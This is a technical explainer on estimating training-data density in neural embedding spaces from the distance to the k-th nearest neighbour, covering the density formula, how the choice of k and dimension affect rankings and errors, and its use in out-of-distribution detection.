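# Nearest-neighbour estimates of training-data density in embedding space, and how they depend on the number of neighbours

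## What does it mean for training data to support a region of embedding space?

Nearest-neighbour density estimation is a way to judge how many of a neural network's training examples resemble a given input. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, which gives its position in an embedding space with one dimension per number. The training data support the region around a new input if many training examples lie close to it, and support is weak if even the closest ones are far away. Researchers usually measure this by choosing a number of neighbours, k, and finding the distance from the new input to its kth-nearest training example.

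### Encoders, embeddings and the reference set

The encoder is the part of the network that produces this list, which is called the input's embedding. According to *Embeddings*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, the distance between two items in embedding space represents their relative similarity. Two photographs of dogs should be close together, and a photograph of a lorry should be farther away. For a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, researchers commonly take the embedding from the penultimate layer, the last stage of computation before the category scores.

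The ambient dimension of an embedding space is the number of coordinates in each embedding. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used embeddings of small images with 512 coordinates. Current general-purpose encoders produce longer embeddings. *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) presents a model that maps text, images, video and audio to embeddings with up to 3,072 coordinates, and Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, cite 4,096 for the latest version of the image encoder DINO.

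The reference set is the stored collection of training embeddings in which a program looks for neighbours, and n is its size. It may hold the whole training set, a sample of it, or only one category. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) studied small changes that flip a classifier's prediction, and they measured support only among examples of the category to which the prediction would switch. This restriction can change the measured support, because a point can be close to many training examples and still be far from every example of one particular category.

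Raw inputs are poorly suited to nearest-neighbour density estimates, which is why an encoder first converts them to embeddings. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and one of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image encoders, consists of 150,528. No realistic training set fills such a space densely enough for a direct estimate. Distances between raw inputs are also poor guides to resemblance, because shifting a picture by one pixel can change most of its numbers without changing anything a viewer would care about. Raw text has the further problem that its length varies. An embedding need not be shorter than the input (the longest Gemini vector also has 3,072 numbers), so much of its advantage lies in how it arranges the examples.

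### Why anyone asks about support

Training adjusts a model until its outputs on the training examples are good. In a region with few examples, training does little to constrain the output. A test set drawn from the same source will also contain few cases from that region, so high overall accuracy is weak evidence about what the model does there.

A model's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether its training data support an input. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for inputs that are "confidently predicted yet weakly supported" by the training data. Their example is two interlocking crescents of points, one per category. A score based on how closely the two categories compete flagged errors near the boundary between them, but it rated points far from the boundary as safe even when they lay outside both crescents. A score based on density flagged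 those outlying points but missed errors near the boundary. Li and colleagues combined the two scores to decide which test inputs people should label first, so that they would find misclassified inputs early. The combination did best in 14 of 18 settings, against up to 22 other methods.

A model can still predict accurately where support is weak if the underlying relationship is smooth. *A Hybrid Gaussian Process-Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (2026) concerns the factor by which engineers must lower the theoretical buckling load of thin spherical shells. The study sorts its test cases into five groups by their mean distance to the nearest training cases. Most predictions were close to the measured values, including many in the sparser groups. However, the distances were between standardised engineering measurements, with no neural encoder involved, and every case came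 from within the range of the experiments.

### Density, with two coordinates first

Suppose an embedding had only two coordinates, so that we could plot a reference set of 1,000 examples as dots on a sheet of paper. To estimate the density around a spot, we divide the share of dots in a small area around it by the size of that area. If 30 of the 1,000 dots fall within one square centimetre, the estimate there is 0.03 per square centimetre. The density itself is a property of the process that produced the dots, and the dots are only evidence about it. A blank patch may be a region where the process rarely or never puts dots, or one where none of the 1,000 happened to land.

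One way to estimate density is to count the points in a fixed area. *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026) does this for text used to fine-tune a language model. It projects the embeddings onto a plane with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data, and counts the points in each cell of a grid. Most cells held 30 to 50 samples. With a cut-off of ten, about 1,000 cells counted as sparse; the procedure skips empty cells. Such projections do not preserve exact distances, as Gemou and colleagues warn about UMAP, a similar method. The same grid would not work in the full space, because ten divisions per axis, which make 100 cells on a plane, would make $10^{512}$ cells in 512 dimensions, nearly all of them empty.

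The other way is to fix the count and measure the area, by widening a circle centred on the new input until it contains k dots. *Nonparametric classification and nonparametric density function estimation* (Loftsgaarden, 1965) illustrates this with circles around one point that pass through the closest sample, the next closest, and so on. For k = 10, the circle might need a radius of one centimetre in a crowded part of the sheet and four centimetres near the edge. This radius is called the k-NN radius, $r_k$. In more dimensions, the same procedure uses a ball instead of a circle, and dividing k by n times the ball's volume gives a density estimate. Gemou and colleagues use the radius, with k = 20, as their measure of local support, where a small radius means strong support. They call it an imperfect proxy because it is sensitive to sample size, to unequal numbers of examples per category,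 and to embeddings that crowd into a few directions.

Both methods go back to *Discriminatory Analysis* (Fix and Hodges, 1951), a report on assigning an observation to one of two populations whose distributions are unknown. Fix and Hodges first counted the sample points in a small neighbourhood of fixed size, then proposed choosing k and growing the neighbourhood until it held k points. *A Nonparametric Estimate of a Multivariate Density Function* (Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry, 1965) proposed an estimator for the density of a single population and proved it consistent, meaning that it approaches the true density as the sample grows, at any point where that density is positive and continuous.

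### Distance and dimension

How close two points are depends on how distance is measured. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, compares only their directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart by the first measure and 0 apart by the second, because they point the same way. Sun and colleagues and Li and colleagues both divide every embedding by its length before searching, which places all the points on a sphere of radius 1. On that sphere the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both measures give the same neighbours in the same order. Without this step, the nearest training example can depend on which measure is used.

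The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates in an embedding. The intrinsic dimension is the smaller number of directions in which the embeddings actually vary. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives the example of a circle drawn in three-dimensional space. The ambient dimension is 3, but the intrinsic dimension is 1 because a point on the circle can move only clockwise or counter-clockwise. Many researchers suspect that images and text similarly lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. This is called the manifold hypothesis, and it remains under debate.

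A more exact definition of intrinsic dimension is the pointwise dimension that Schulte and Rügamer use, which measures how fast the probability inside a small ball grows with the ball's radius. Doubling the radius roughly doubles that probability if the data lie along a curve, quadruples it if they lie on a sheet, and multiplies it by $2^m$ if the intrinsic dimension is m. The k-NN radius depends on this growth rate. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) derives a bound on the expected radius for data on a curved surface, and the bound depends on the intrinsic dimension but not directly on the ambient dimension. A large number of coordinates, such as 4,096, therefore does not by itself show that neighbours are useless.

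It would help to know the intrinsic dimension of a given set of embeddings, but it is hard to estimate reliably. The common estimators use ratios of nearest-neighbour distances, and Schulte and Rügamer show that they fall further below the true value as that value rises. They also show that the estimates are unreliable even for comparisons. They prove that the pointwise dimension cannot increase from one layer of a network to the next if each layer stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor, as nearly all standard layers do, yet the published estimates increase in the early layers.

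### Three questions for one number

Researchers use the k-NN radius for three purposes, each with different requirements: to judge which of two points has better support, to estimate the density at a point, and to decide whether a point has any support at all.

Ranking points by estimated density requires only their radii, provided k and the reference set are the same. A point with $r_k$ = 0.4 then ranks above a point with $r_k$ = 0.8. *SubZeroCore* (2025), a method for picking small, representative training subsets, relies on this. The order of the estimates can still differ from the order of the true densities. Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, split the logarithm of the radius into a part that depends on local density and local intrinsic dimension, and a part that is sampling noise. For a fixed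 k, the noise does not disappear however large the reference set becomes. If the data form a curve around one point and a surface around another, ranking the two points by radius also confuses differences in density with differences in dimension. It isn't clear what the right ranking would be, since points per centimetre and points per square centimetre have no common scale.

Calculating a density value also requires the volume of the ball, which depends on the dimension. For the same two radii, 0.4 and 0.8, the density at the first point is 4 times that at the second if the data lie on a plane. The factor is about a million if the data vary in 20 directions, and about $10^{154}$ if they vary in all 512 coordinates of an embedding. The ranking is the same in all three cases, even though the density values differ enormously.

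Many uses of density avoid the difficulty because they never need the density's actual value. Fix and Hodges only had to decide which of two populations was denser at one spot, after weighting. Both estimates referred to the same region, so its volume cancelled, and their rule compared the share of each sample that fell inside. The dimension cancels in a similar way in the density score of Li and colleagues, who describe the score as an absolute measurement, in contrast to the comparison between categories. Their formula raises the radius to the power of the dimension, but they then take logarithms and rescale the results to run from 0 to 1 over the test set. This removes the dimension and leaves the logarithm of the radius on a new scale, so the score gives an input's position relative to the other test inputs.

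Deciding whether the training data supports a particular point requires choosing a threshold for the radius. Sun and colleagues use a threshold to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those that come from a different distribution than the training data. They typically set it so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, which means about 5% are wrongly rejected. This method requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs. However, two points with nearly equal support can be classified differently. If the threshold is 0.60, a point with a radius of 0.59 counts as familiar and one with a radius of 0.61 counts as OOD.

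Published experiments mostly report three measures:

- **AUROC** is the probability that a detector gives a random OOD input a stranger score than a random familiar one. At 0.9 it gets nine such pairs in ten the right way round, and at 0.5 it is guessing.
- **FPR95** is the share of OOD inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold lets through 95% of familiar inputs. At 30%, three strange inputs in ten go unnoticed.
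- **Spearman correlation** compares two rankings on a scale from -1 to 1. If k = 10 and k = 50 put all points in the same order, it is 1, even if every radius is twice as long for k = 50.

A detector can rank pictures well and still misclassify many of them. The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues, applied to a network trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories), reached an average AUROC of 94.55% over five sets of unfamiliar pictures. Its average FPR95 was 29.15%, so it accepted more than a quarter of the unfamiliar pictures as familiar.

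All three measures depend only on the order of the scores, so raising every radius to the 512th power and adjusting the threshold to match changes none of them. A detector could therefore do perfectly on all three even if its density values were wrong by a factor of a million. Testing those values requires data whose true density is known.

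## How does the distance to the k-th neighbour become a density estimate?

The ball that reaches from a query point x to its k-th neighbour contains a share k/n of the reference set. Dividing this share by the ball's volume, which follows from its radius, gives the k-NN density estimate:

$$f_k(x) = \frac{k}{n \, v_d \, r_k(x)^d}$$

Here d is the number of dimensions and $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is π in two dimensions and 4π/3 in three.

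### From a radius to a density

Dasgupta and Kpotufe, in *Optimal rates for k-NN density and mode estimation*, justify the formula with two approximations. If the true density f barely changes within a distance r of x, the probability that a random point lands in the ball of radius r around x is about the density at x times the ball's volume, $f(x) \, v_d \, r^d$. If the ball contains k of n randomly drawn points, that probability is probably close to k/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for f(x) gives the estimate. A smaller k keeps the ball smaller, so the density changes less inside it, but a larger k makes k/n a more reliable measure of the probability.

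Suppose a reference set has 10,000 points in two dimensions, and the 20th neighbour of a query lies at a distance of 0.1. The share of points within that distance is 20/10,000 = 0.002, and the area of the circle with that radius is π × 0.1² ≈ 0.0314, so the estimate is about 0.064 per unit of area. The estimate is a density, not a probability, so it can exceed 1. If the 20th neighbour were at a distance of 0.01, it would be about 6.4.

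Some papers use k − 1 instead of k. *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) does so because the ball stops exactly at the k-th point, so its size depends on the sample. Across many random reference sets of size n, the true probability inside the ball varies in the same way as the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows the Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. The average probability is k/(n + 1), which is almost exactly k/n. However, the density estimate has the volume in its denominator, so its average depends on the average of one divided by the probability. That average is n/(k − 1), which is larger than n/k.

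In the example, the average inverse is 10,000/19 ≈ 526, whereas the formula with k implicitly uses 500. The formula with k therefore overestimates the density on average, by about 5% for k = 20 and by a factor of two for k = 2. For k = 1, the average estimate is infinite. The formula with k − 1 is right on average if the density is uniform inside the ball. Replacing k with k − 1 multiplies every estimate by the same number, so it never changes a ranking.

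### An average over the ball

Zhao and Lai point out that the formula estimates the average density inside the ball. This can differ from the density at the centre if the density varies inside the ball or if part of the ball lies outside the region where data can occur. For example, if a query is on the straight edge of a uniform region, half of its ball is empty, so the estimate is about half the true density. Zhao and Lai correct for this by counting only the volume inside the region, but that requires knowing where the region ends, which nobody knows for a set of embeddings.

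The error can be large far from the data, where the ball has to be very big to reach k points. Zhao and Lai show that the estimate adds up to infinity over all of space, whereas a true density must add up to 1. Beyond the outermost reference point, the estimate falls only about as fast as one over the distance to the power d, which is too slow for a finite total. The estimate also stays positive however far a query is from the training data, so the formula cannot by itself identify a point with no support.

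### Ranking needs only the radius

When k, n and d are fixed, only the radius $r_k$ differs between points in the formula, so ranking points from highest to lowest estimated density is the same as ranking them from smallest to largest $r_k$. Dasgupta and Kpotufe prove that returning the sample point with the highest estimate is a simple way to locate the peak of a density. That point has the shortest k-NN radius, so a program can find it without calculating any volume.

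Detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the same shortcut. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets out the procedure. A program finds the distance from each reference point to its k-th neighbour, sorts these distances from shortest to longest, and uses the one at position n(1 − α) as the threshold, where α is the share of familiar inputs the user is willing to reject. With 10,000 points and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 9,500th distance. The search has to leave out the reference point itself, which is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero. Otherwise the program uses k − 1 neighbours when it sets the threshold and k when it tests new inputs.

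Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on the radius can be equivalent to a threshold on the estimated probability that an input is familiar. They assume that a share ε of incoming inputs is OOD, and that these inputs have a constant density $c_0$ wherever the density of familiar inputs is below a certain level, and zero density elsewhere. Under these assumptions, accepting an input when its estimated probability of being familiar is at least β is the same as accepting it when

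$$r_k \le \left( \frac{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)\,k}{\beta\,\varepsilon\,c_b\,n\,c_0} \right)^{1/(m-1)}$$

where m is the number of coordinates and $c_b$ is a constant that converts radii to volumes. In practice ε and $c_0$ are unknown, but the user can replace the whole right-hand side with a measured radius, such as the 9,500th distance above.

The theorem gives a reason to threshold the radius, but little indication of how often the resulting decisions are right. It concerns estimated densities, so any error in the estimate carries over to the decision. Its assumption also excludes the hardest case, in which the encoder places unfamiliar inputs where the training data are dense.

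### The exponent makes the density value unusable

The formula raises the radius to the power d, so when d is large, a small difference in radius makes a large difference in the estimated density. If the radius is 10% larger, the estimate falls by a factor of about 1.2 at d = 2, 6.7 at d = 20, and $10^{21}$ at d = 512. At d = 512, even a 1% increase lowers the estimate by a factor of about 160.

The numbers are also awkward to compute. In 512 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has a volume of about $10^{-380}$, which is smaller than any positive number that standard 64-bit arithmetic can represent. If a ball of radius 0.6 contains one point in a thousand, the formula gives a density of about $10^{490}$. Taking logarithms makes these numbers manageable, but we still have to decide which d to use.

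Sun and colleagues use m − 1 because their embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the space around it. The difference between 512 and 511 is minor if the data vary in only about 20 directions. *Nearest-Neighbor Radii under Dependent Sampling* (2026) uses the local geometric dimension s, and under its assumptions the radius grows in proportion to $(k/n)^{1/s}$. Solving the density formula for the radius, with s in place of d, gives the same relation.

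This gives a way to check the exponent. *Nearest-Neighbor Radii under Dependent Sampling* varies k and n on real datasets, with up to 2,000 reference points and 300 queries each, and fits a line to the average radius against k/n on logarithmic axes. In the ideal case the slope is 1/s. Raising k from 20 to 200 should make the radius 3.2 times as long if the data vary in 2 directions, 12% longer if they vary in 20, and 0.45% longer if they vary in 512. If the radius grows by 12% for 512-coordinate embeddings, 512 is probably the wrong exponent. The check is rough because the density may also change as the ball grows.

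Using too large an exponent also magnifies sampling noise. If the data vary in 20 directions and k = 20, chance typically shifts the radius by about 1%. This changes the density estimate by about a fifth with the correct exponent of 20, but more than a hundredfold with an exponent of 512.

The exponent can matter even when nobody reports a density, because some methods combine densities with other quantities. Li and colleagues estimate how likely an input is to belong to a category by multiplying the category's density near the input by the category's share of the training set. When they compare two categories, the volume constant cancels, but the ratio of the radii is still raised to the power d. At d = 512, a 1% shorter radius outweighs a hundredfold difference in category size, so the category shares have almost no influence on the result.

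### How k can reverse a ranking

The ranking can depend on k, but not on d. Suppose 10,000 reference points lie in a plane. Ten form an isolated group, spread evenly over a disc of radius 0.05, and the other 9,990 form a large, uniform cluster. Query A is in the middle of the group of ten, 3 units from the nearest point of the cluster. Query B is at the edge of the cluster, and its tenth neighbour is 0.20 away.

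| k | Radius at A | Radius at B | Estimated density at A | Estimated density at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.127 | 0.008 |
| 11 | 3.00 | 0.21 | 0.00004 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 3.20 | 0.45 | 0.00016 | 0.008 |

With k = 10, the estimated density is 16 times as high at A as at B, but with k = 11 it is about 200 times as high at B as at A. The estimate at B hardly changes because the points there are spread evenly over all these distances. The estimate at A drops sharply because the eleventh neighbour belongs to the cluster, so the circle has to extend across the gap to reach it.

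Both rankings are calculated correctly, and which one is useful depends on whether ten examples are enough for the model to learn from. The model may well have learned something from ten photographs of a rare breed of dog, but ten near-copies of a single photograph may be worth little more than one example. A group with fewer than k members cannot by itself give a nearby query a short radius, so k is the smallest group size that counts as support.

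That size refers to the reference set, which may be only a sample of the training data. When Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet training images (a large collection in 1,000 categories), they reduced k from 1,000 to 10, so a group still needed roughly 1,000 training images to count. If they had left k at 1,000, it would have needed about 100,000.

### Variants of the score

Many detectors use the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours instead of the distance to the k-th. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) uses the mean to find unfamiliar regions within an image, comparing the features at each location with a library of features from the training images. *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* (2023) treats the two scores as different weightings of the same k distances, with all the weight on the largest for the k-th distance and equal weights for the mean.

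The mean distance to the k nearest neighbours jumps less sharply than the k-th distance as k increases. At query A, the mean rises from about 0.04 to 0.31 between k = 10 and k = 11, while the k-th distance rises from 0.05 to 3.00. The ranking of A and B still reverses at k = 11, because the mean at B is only 0.15. Where the density is uniform, the mean is about d/(d + 1) times the k-th distance in d dimensions, so in 20 dimensions the two differ by about 5% everywhere and rank points almost identically. This may help explain why Sun and colleagues found similar performance for both on ImageNet, with the best k chosen separately for each. They prefer the k-th distance because the density formula applies to it directly.

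*Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) includes a less common score alongside these two: the length of the average vector from the query to its k neighbours. Inside a cluster the vectors point in all directions and mostly cancel, while at the edge they point the same way. The score therefore measures how one-sided the neighbours are rather than how dense the region is. A query at the centre of a ring of neighbours would score zero however far away the ring was.

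The class-conditional radius is the distance to the k-th neighbour within one category. Gemou and colleagues use this radius to measure support, with the same k for every category. They caution that the radius is harder to interpret for encoders that place images and text in a shared space, where distances also reflect how the encoder aligns the two.

Li and colleagues argue that using the same k can mislead when categories differ in size. In a category of 5,000 examples, 20 neighbours are 0.4% of the total, but in a category of 100 they are 20%, so the ball must cover much more of the category. Li and colleagues instead set k to a fixed fraction η of each category's size. The density formula then becomes $\eta / (v_d r^d)$, which no longer contains the size. But the smallest group that counts as support now differs between categories. With η = 0.01, k is 50 in the larger category and 1 in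 the smaller, where a single mislabelled example would count as support.

The local outlier factor (LOF) is the average density at a point's k nearest neighbours divided by the density at the point itself. Density here is one divided by the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, where any distance shorter than the neighbour's own k-NN radius is replaced by that radius. This replacement reduces random variation among points that are close together. A LOF near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its surroundings, and a value well above 1 means it is sparser.

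A query in a region that is sparse throughout can therefore have an LOF near 1, even though its k-NN radius is large. LOF is useful for finding points that stand out locally, but it is a poor measure of how much training data is nearby. On the same CIFAR-10 embeddings, Sun and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 93.47% for LOF and 97.93% for the k-NN radius. The FPR95 values differed much more, at 40.06% and 11.07%. They ran LOF only with k = 50, so a different k might have narrowed the gap.

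A kernel density estimate fixes the width of the neighbourhood instead of the number of neighbours. It places a small bump, often bell-shaped, on every reference point and adds up their heights at the query. If each bump is a flat disc whose radius equals the query's own k-NN radius, the result is exactly the k-NN estimate. A fixed width avoids the sudden jump at the eleventh neighbour, but the choice of width can still reverse a ranking. With discs of radius 0.05, query A has ten points in range and B has at most one or two, but with radius 0.5, A still has ten and B has about 60.

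Niihori, Katsuoka and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant k-Nearest Neighbors Anomaly Detection by Selective Inference*, use the score

$$\log r_k - \frac{\log k}{d}$$

to select candidate anomalies before they test them for statistical significance. They subtract the second term because the radius grows with k, and they refer to a textbook for the details. The density formula shows why the term has this form, since the score equals $-\frac{1}{d}\log(n \, v_d \, f_k)$. For a fixed k it ranks points exactly as the radius does, but it also allows comparisons between different values of k. At query B, the score is −2.76 for k = 10, 11 and 50. At query A, it jumps from −4.15 to −0.10 when k goes from 10 to 11.

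Niihori and colleagues also describe choosing k by trying several values for each test point and keeping the one that gives the highest score. For query A, this rule selects k = 11 from the three values in the table. A looks most isolated at that value, and the group of ten provides no support.

The rule is also sensitive to d. Suppose the embeddings have 512 coordinates but vary in only 20 directions. For k = 200, the second term should be about 0.26, using d = 20, but using d = 512 makes it only 0.01. The score then keeps rising with k where the density is uniform, so the rule picks the largest k available.

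## How large should k be in theory?

When k is small, the density estimate depends heavily on the chance positions of a few reference points. Increasing k reduces this error but expands the ball into regions where the density differs from the density at the query. The best k balances these two errors and depends on the size of the reference set, the number of dimensions and how quickly the density changes.

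### Noise from few neighbours, bias from distant ones

If the density is uniform inside the ball, chance is the only source of error. Zhao and Lai calculate that the standard deviation of the estimate is then about $1/\sqrt{k-2}$ of the true density, or roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$ for all but the smallest k. The rougher formula gives a standard deviation of 45% of the true density at k = 5, 22% at k = 20 and 3% at k = 1,000.

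Bias is the systematic error that comes from averaging over the ball. Suppose that 10,000 reference points follow a two-dimensional bell curve. One query is at the centre and another is four standard deviations out, where only about three of the points lie farther from the centre. The true density is about 3,000 times as high at the centre as at the outer query. The table leaves out noise by calculating each estimate from a ball that contains exactly k/n of the probability.

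| k | Noise | Estimate ÷ true density, centre | Estimate ÷ true density, outer query | Estimated density ratio, centre to outer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1.00 | 3.3 | 910 |
| 20 | 22% | 1.00 | 6.7 | 450 |
| 200 | 7% | 0.99 | 27 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.95 | 72 | 39 |

At the centre, k = 1,000 works well, with 3% noise and 5% bias. At the outer query, every k in the table gives a poor density value, because the ball has to extend towards the centre to contain k points. The ranking of the two queries is still correct in every row.

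In general, the bias is of order

$$\left(\frac{k}{n f(x)}\right)^{b/d}$$

where f(x) is the true density at the query, d is the number of dimensions and b describes how smooth the density is. Singh and Póczos (2016), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Fixed-k Nearest Neighbor Density Functional Estimators*, take this expression from *Multivariate k-nearest neighbor density estimates* (Mack and Rosenblatt, 1979). If the density changes at most in proportion to distance, b is 1. If the density has a smoothly varying slope, b is 2, because a steady slope raises the density on one side of the ball as much as it lowers it on the other, so only the curvature matters. The density f(x) is in the denominator, so the bias is worst where data are scarce.

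### How fast k should grow with the reference set

The oldest results concern what happens as n grows without limit. Biau and Devroye (2015), in *Lectures on the Nearest Neighbor Method*, prove that the estimate approaches the true density at almost every point if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Increasing k removes the noise, and decreasing k/n shrinks the ball, which removes the bias. Setting k to the square root of n satisfies both conditions. For 10,000 points, this makes k 100, or 1% of the data, and for a million points it makes k 1,000, or 0.1%.

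A constant k = 20 fails the condition on k, and a constant share of the data, such as the 1% of each category in the earlier example, fails the condition on k/n. Devroye and Wagner (1977), in *The Strong Uniform Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Density Estimates*, showed that even the largest error anywhere in the space shrinks to zero if k also grows faster than log n and the density is uniformly continuous, which rules out sudden jumps. These conditions don't determine k for any particular reference set, because if the square root of n satisfies them, so does a thousand times the square root of n.

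To find a more specific growth rate, we can set the two errors equal. Ignoring constants, the bias is $(k/n)^{b/d}$ and the noise is $k^{-1/2}$. They are equal when

$$k = n^{2b/(2b+d)}$$

and both are then $n^{-b/(2b+d)}$. Dasgupta and Kpotufe prove a result of this form. With high probability, the error of the estimate is at most of order $f(x)/\sqrt{k}$, under these conditions:

- Near x, the density differs from f(x) by at most a constant L times the distance to the power b.
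- The reference set is sufficiently large, and k is at least of order $\log^2 n$.
- k is small enough that the density changes by no more than about $f(x)/\sqrt{k}$ inside the ball. In symbols, $v_d \left(1/(L\sqrt{k})\right)^{d/b} f(x) \ge Ck/n$ for some constant C.

Under these conditions, k can be of order $n^{2b/(2b+d)}$, and no other method's worst-case error shrinks at a faster rate. But the condition on the ball is hardest to meet where the density f(x) is low or changes quickly. A k that is small enough in the middle of the data may therefore be far too large at the edge.

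The constants are also unknown in practice. Fukunaga and Hostetler (1973), in *Optimization of k nearest neighbor density estimates*, derived a formula for the best k that depends on the sample size, the dimension and the underlying distribution, so using it requires knowing a good deal about the density we want to estimate. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, describe a similar problem for nearest-neighbour prediction, where the guarantees depend on smoothness constants that are difficult to estimate from a real dataset.

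### The best k falls quickly with dimension

For a smoothly curved density, b = 2, so k should grow as $n^{4/(4+d)}$. The table shows this k for a reference set of 50,000 points, with the unknown constant set to 1. It also shows the number of points needed for k to reach 100, where the noise is 10%, and the value of d log n, which matters for the guarantees below.

| Dimension d | k = n^(4/(4+d)) | Noise at this k | Points needed for k = 100 | d log n |
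|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,360 | 3% | 1,000 | 22 |
| 10 | 22 | 21% | 10 million | 108 |
| 20 | 6 | 41% | $10^{12}$ | 216 |
| 512 | 1 | about 100% | $10^{258}$ | 5,540 |

The best k falls as the dimension rises because a ball that holds a given share of the data is relatively wider in higher dimensions. Suppose 50,000 points fill a large ball evenly. In two dimensions, a ball at the centre that contains 20 of them has 3% of the radius of one that contains half of them. In 20 dimensions it has 70%, so the 20 nearest neighbours are hardly local. Sricharan, Raich and Hero (2010), in *Empirical estimation of entropy functionals with confidence*, give the same explanation. For a fixed k and sample size, bias rises with dimension, so k has to fall to keep the neighbourhood small.

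If the embeddings lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the relevant row of the table is the one for the surface's dimension. *k-Nearest neighbor density estimation on Riemannian Manifolds* (2011) uses the same rate, $n^{4/(d+4)}$, for data on curved surfaces, where d is the dimension of the surface. If embeddings with 512 coordinates varied in only ten directions, the suggested k would be of order 22 rather than 1.

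These values of k conflict with the conditions for the error bounds. The lemma behind Dasgupta and Kpotufe's results assumes that k is at least d ln n. For d = 20 this minimum is 216, but the growth rate gives k = 6. The growth rate would reach the minimum at about 80 million points for d = 10 and about $3 \times 10^{17}$ points for d = 20.

Their explicit upper bound on the estimate needs an even larger k, at least $4C^2$, where

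$$C = 16 \log(2/\delta)\sqrt{d \log n}$$

and δ is the permitted probability of failure. For 50,000 points and δ = 0.05, k would have to be about 300,000 in two dimensions and three million in 20 dimensions. Both exceed the size of the reference set, so the bound gives no guarantee at all for this sample.

With 50,000 points in 20 dimensions, this theory offers no k that both balances the errors and guarantees accurate density values throughout the space. The conflict doesn't show that either 6 or 216 is the right k. The growth rate describes how k should change as n increases, but doesn't fix its value at any given n. The d log n requirement is large because the lemma covers every ball in the space at once. At a single point chosen in advance, the noise is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ even if k is much smaller than d log n.

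A rough calculation suggests that the exact choice may matter less in 20 dimensions than in two. Combining noise and bias as a root mean square, with all constants again set to 1, gives these total errors for 50,000 points:

| k | Total error, d = 2 | Total error, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 23 | 21% | 51% |
| 216 | 7% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 68% |

In two dimensions, a good choice of k reduces the error more than tenfold. In 20 dimensions, the error is above 50% for every k, because a larger k reduces the noise but increases the bias. The bias is already 40% at k = 5 and reaches 68% at k = 1,000. With real constants, these figures could be much larger or smaller. But if an experiment in a high-dimensional space gives similar results for k = 20 and k = 200, that is weak evidence that the density values are accurate, since both sets of values could have a large bias.

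### Edges and tails

People usually ask about support at points near the edge of the training data or beyond it, where the theory is weakest. Many theorems exclude such points by assumption. *Efficient Estimation of High Information Projections using Nearest Neighbours* (2026) notes that results on nearest-neighbour estimation commonly assume that the data lie in a region with a fairly smooth boundary and that the density stays above some positive level throughout that region. A bell curve violates this assumption because its density gets arbitrarily close to zero. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that the k-NN estimate matches the true density up to constant factors, but only in regions of high density and with k at least of order log n.

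Zhao and Lai analyse edges and tails separately. For edges, they assume that the data occupy a bounded region with a limited surface area, that the density inside has positive lower and upper limits, and that it changes at most in proportion to distance. The expected total error, which adds up the absolute error over the whole region, is then at most of order

$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d} + k^{-1/2}$$

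and the best k is of order $n^{2/(d+2)}$. The estimates near the edge are too low, as described earlier, but the total error still shrinks at the best possible rate, because the balls get smaller as n grows and fewer of them cross the edge.

The largest error in the region does not shrink to zero, however many points there are. Zhao and Lai prove that no other estimator can avoid this unless it has information about where the region ends. In the version published in 2022, they show that edges also slow convergence when large errors count for more than small ones. If the errors are squared before they are added up, the best rate for the k-NN estimate drops from $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ to $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$.

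A large share of the points can lie near the edge of the data, especially in high dimensions. If data fill a unit square evenly, 19% of the points lie within 0.05 of an edge. In a 20-dimensional unit cube, 88% lie within 0.05 of a face. Sricharan and colleagues find that the bias shrinks like $(k/n)^{2/d}$ in the interior but does not shrink at points whose balls cross the boundary. They correct for this by identifying the boundary points and replacing their estimates with values extrapolated from nearby interior points.

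The k-NN estimate has infinite total error over an unbounded tail for every k and n, because its integral there is infinite. Biau and Devroye conclude that the estimate is unattractive for applications that need the total error to approach zero, although it can still be accurate at individual points.

Zhao and Lai correct the estimate in the tail by limiting the radius to a maximum, a. If the k-th neighbour is within a, they use the usual estimate. If it is farther away, their truncated estimator divides the fraction of reference points within a of the query by the volume of a ball of radius a. A query with no points within a gets an estimate of zero, which the ordinary formula can never give. If the density's slope and curvature decrease along with the density, and the tail is not too heavy, the total error shrinks at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

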